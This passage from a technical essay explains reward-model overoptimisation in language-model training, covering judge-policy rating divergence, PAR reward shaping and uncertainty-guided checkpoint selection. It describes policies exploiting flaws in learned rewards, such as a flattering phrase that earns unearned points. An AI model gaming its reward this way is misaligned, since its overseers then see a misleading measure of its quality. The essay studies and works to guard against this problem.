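In language-model training, errors in the learned reward often go uncorrected. Developers typically collect preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and freeze it. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this with short stories. Their reference judge was a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, froze those, and trained story-writing policies against them with online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). In each round, a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge picked one, and the policy was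 updated towards the chosen story.

They rated the versions of each policy on an Elo scale, like chess players, once by the small judge's verdicts and once by the reference judge's. In one run the policy and the small judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict:

| Training step | Rating by the policy's own judge | Rating by the reference judge |
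|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1971 | 502 |

The two scales are separate, so ratings can be compared within a column but not across columns, as with 1808 and 803. On an Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. By these ratings, the small judge would prefer the later version's story about 72% of the time, while the reference judge would prefer the earlier version's about 85% of the time. A user who relied on the learned reward would therefore choose the wrong checkpoint of the two, at least by the reference judge's standard.

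This is a single run, and the ratings are noisy. The reference rating fell by 76 points between steps 450 and 460, though the total fall of 301 points is much larger. The reference judge is also a learned substitute for a panel of readers. In another run, with a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line. Readers might have rated those stories lower than the reference judge did.

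Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why the ratings diverged. The size of the policy may matter. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest reference rating near the end of training, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would make the last checkpoint a worse default for them.

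A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories didn't predict how well it would work in training. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate, but judges that gave only a verdict led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The two types were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of this difference. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of run, it preferred the verdict-only story in 42, which is close to even. Among seven versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

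An accurate reward model can also make training slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time scales as the inverse cube root of the scores' variance. If two answers are equally likely, scoring them 0.50 and 0.52 instead of 0 and 1 reduces the variance by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long. A reward model can therefore be good for ranking finished checkpoints and poor for training a policy, or the reverse.

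### When the reward is correct but the questions differ

Training reward can be a poor guide to benchmark accuracy even when the reward contains no errors. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared seven methods of choosing the training problems. The correlation between training reward and accuracy on separate benchmarks was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven methods.

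One method chose the training problems that least activated the parts of the network associated with reasoning. Its models ended training with an average reward of only 0.265 but had the highest accuracy of the seven methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, at 85.8%. The method with the highest training reward, 0.775, did worse on the difficult AIME competition than choosing training problems at random.

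The runs used different problems, and a model that gets 27% of a hard set right may be better than one that gets 78% of an easier set right. Nothing suggests that the models were exploiting the answer check, so this is not overoptimisation. The result compares different runs rather than checkpoints of one run, but the same problem can affect checkpoints if the questions get harder or easier during training. Comparing each score with a reference score on the same questions would help, much as relative return compares the agent with the expert under the same discriminator.

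### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make such a comparison part of the training reward. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), works as follows:

1. The model from before reinforcement learning writes a reference answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores it.
2. The policy writes its own answer to the same prompt, and the reward model scores that too.
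3. The reward is the difference passed through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives a number between 0 and 1.

reward = sigmoid(score of the policy's answer − score of the reference answer)

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, assuming that this same formula gives the probability that one is preferred to the other. PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of how likely the policy's answer is to beat the reference answer. Fu and colleagues average over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well. Using the sigmoid without a reference answer worked much worse.

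Subtracting the reference score corrects for prompts that get high or low scores regardless of the answer. If the policy scores 5 where the reference scores 4, the reward is 0.73. If the policy scores −1 where the reference scores −3, the reward is 0.88, even though its raw score is lower.

The sigmoid limits how much the policy can gain from extreme scores. Going from level with the reference to 3 points ahead adds 0.45 to the reward, but going from 3 to 6 points ahead adds less than 0.05. This can also change how checkpoints rank when rewards are averaged over many prompts. Suppose one checkpoint is 10 points ahead of the reference on one prompt and 1 point behind on two others, while another is 1 point ahead on all three. The first has the higher average difference, 2.67 to 1, but the second has the higher average PAR reward, 0.73 to 0.51.

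Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on a set of general instructions. Another language model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the starting model:

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| PAR | 75.4% |
| Score rescaled by the lowest and highest so far | 70.9% |
| Score from five reward models merged into one | 63.2% |
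| Unchanged score | 0.4% |

After a second pass, PAR still performed well, while the next two methods got worse. But these results are for the last checkpoint. With the unchanged score, the win rate collapsed once the reward passed a certain level, so an earlier checkpoint from that run would probably have done far better than 0.4%. For someone who picks checkpoints well, PAR's advantage may be much smaller than it is in the table.

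PAR can't remove a flaw that only the trained policy exploits. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 4 extra points to answers that end with a certain flattering phrase, and the reference answer doesn't contain it. PAR gives a reward of 0.98 to an answer that uses the phrase but is no better than the reference, and 0.73 to an answer that is 1 point better but doesn't use it. The sigmoid also doesn't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. Fu and colleagues point out that such shaping therefore has no effect on online DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers. PAR couldn't have prevented the divergence in Raychev and colleagues' run, which used online DPO.

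A high PAR score is not reliable evidence of a good checkpoint either. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference with the judged win rate. The two agreed well up to an estimate of about 0.8, but beyond that the win rate dropped suddenly for reshaping methods other than PAR. PAR avoided most of the drop by keeping the estimate from rising much higher. With the other methods, the checkpoint with the highest estimate could be one that had already collapsed.

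### Reward on the hardest questions

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged but looks only at the questions the model finds hardest. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* uses only numbers that training already logs, so it needs no further answers from the model. For each checkpoint:

1. Take the questions from the training steps just before it, usually the last 100.
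2. Measure how uncertain the model was about each of its answers, and average this over the eight answers it gave to each question.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the questions.
4. Average the reward on those questions. The checkpoint with the highest average wins.

Uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. It is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The reasoning behind the method is that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so hard ones separate them better.

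The experiments used three language models, each with up to about a billion parameters, and three sets of mathematics problems. Each training run saved ten checkpoints, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared the method with four alternatives: the average training reward, the reward on separate validation questions, the last checkpoint, and the average over the samples with the highest rewards.

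Each training set gave 12 comparisons across four test benchmarks. The method was best or tied for best in 6 of the 12 after training on GSM8K, 9 after DeepScaleR (a set of competition problems) and 5 after GSM-symbolic (a variant of GSM8K). The largest gains were on AMC 2023, a school competition. Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM-symbolic scored 56.7% there at the checkpoint this method chose, 52.5% at the one validation reward chose and 47.5% at the last checkpoint. But AMC 2023 has so few problems that each is worth about 2.5 percentage points.

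The comparison also isn't fully blind, because the researchers used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks, to choose the share of questions to keep. When such tuning isn't possible, they recommend 3% for weaker models and 10% for stronger ones, and report that these values do nearly as well. Each step used eight questions, so 3% of a 100-step window is only 24 questions, and the average reward on them could easily be off by 0.1. The questions also differ from one window to the next, so a checkpoint may score well partly because its hard questions were a little easier.

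Most importantly, the method depends on a trustworthy training reward. In these experiments, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. A reward model might be least accurate on unusual answers to hard questions. The average on hard questions could then rise because the policy exploited a flaw in the reward model. The experiments don't test this case.

### Training on relative return

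Training TDIL directly on relative return would change less than one might expect. At any one moment the expert's total is a fixed number, so dividing by it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. Training already pushes up the ratio's numerator, and the cloning and GAIL terms limit the damage this does.

Training on relative return alone would remove that protection. In the five-state chain, the policy would learn to move back and forth between the middle states instead of going to the goal.

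Tuning the whole training process by relative return would also favour settings that lower the expert's score, the denominator of the ratio. Suppose someone tries 1,000 combinations of settings, including the discriminator's, and keeps the run with the highest ratio. An agent that scores 300 points against the expert's 500 has a ratio of 0.60. If another setting makes the discriminator give the expert only 250 points and the agent still 300, the ratio doubles to 1.20 with no change in the agent's behaviour. Choosing among 20 checkpoints of one run gives such errors far fewer chances to decide the result.

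A measure that played no part in training or tuning is useful as a check. Wasserstein distance could be such a check for TDIL, since TDIL doesn't train on it. In the chain, the shuttling agent never reaches the last two states, so it is further from the demonstration than an agent that walks to the goal. If somebody tuned the settings to reduce that distance, it would no longer be an independent check.
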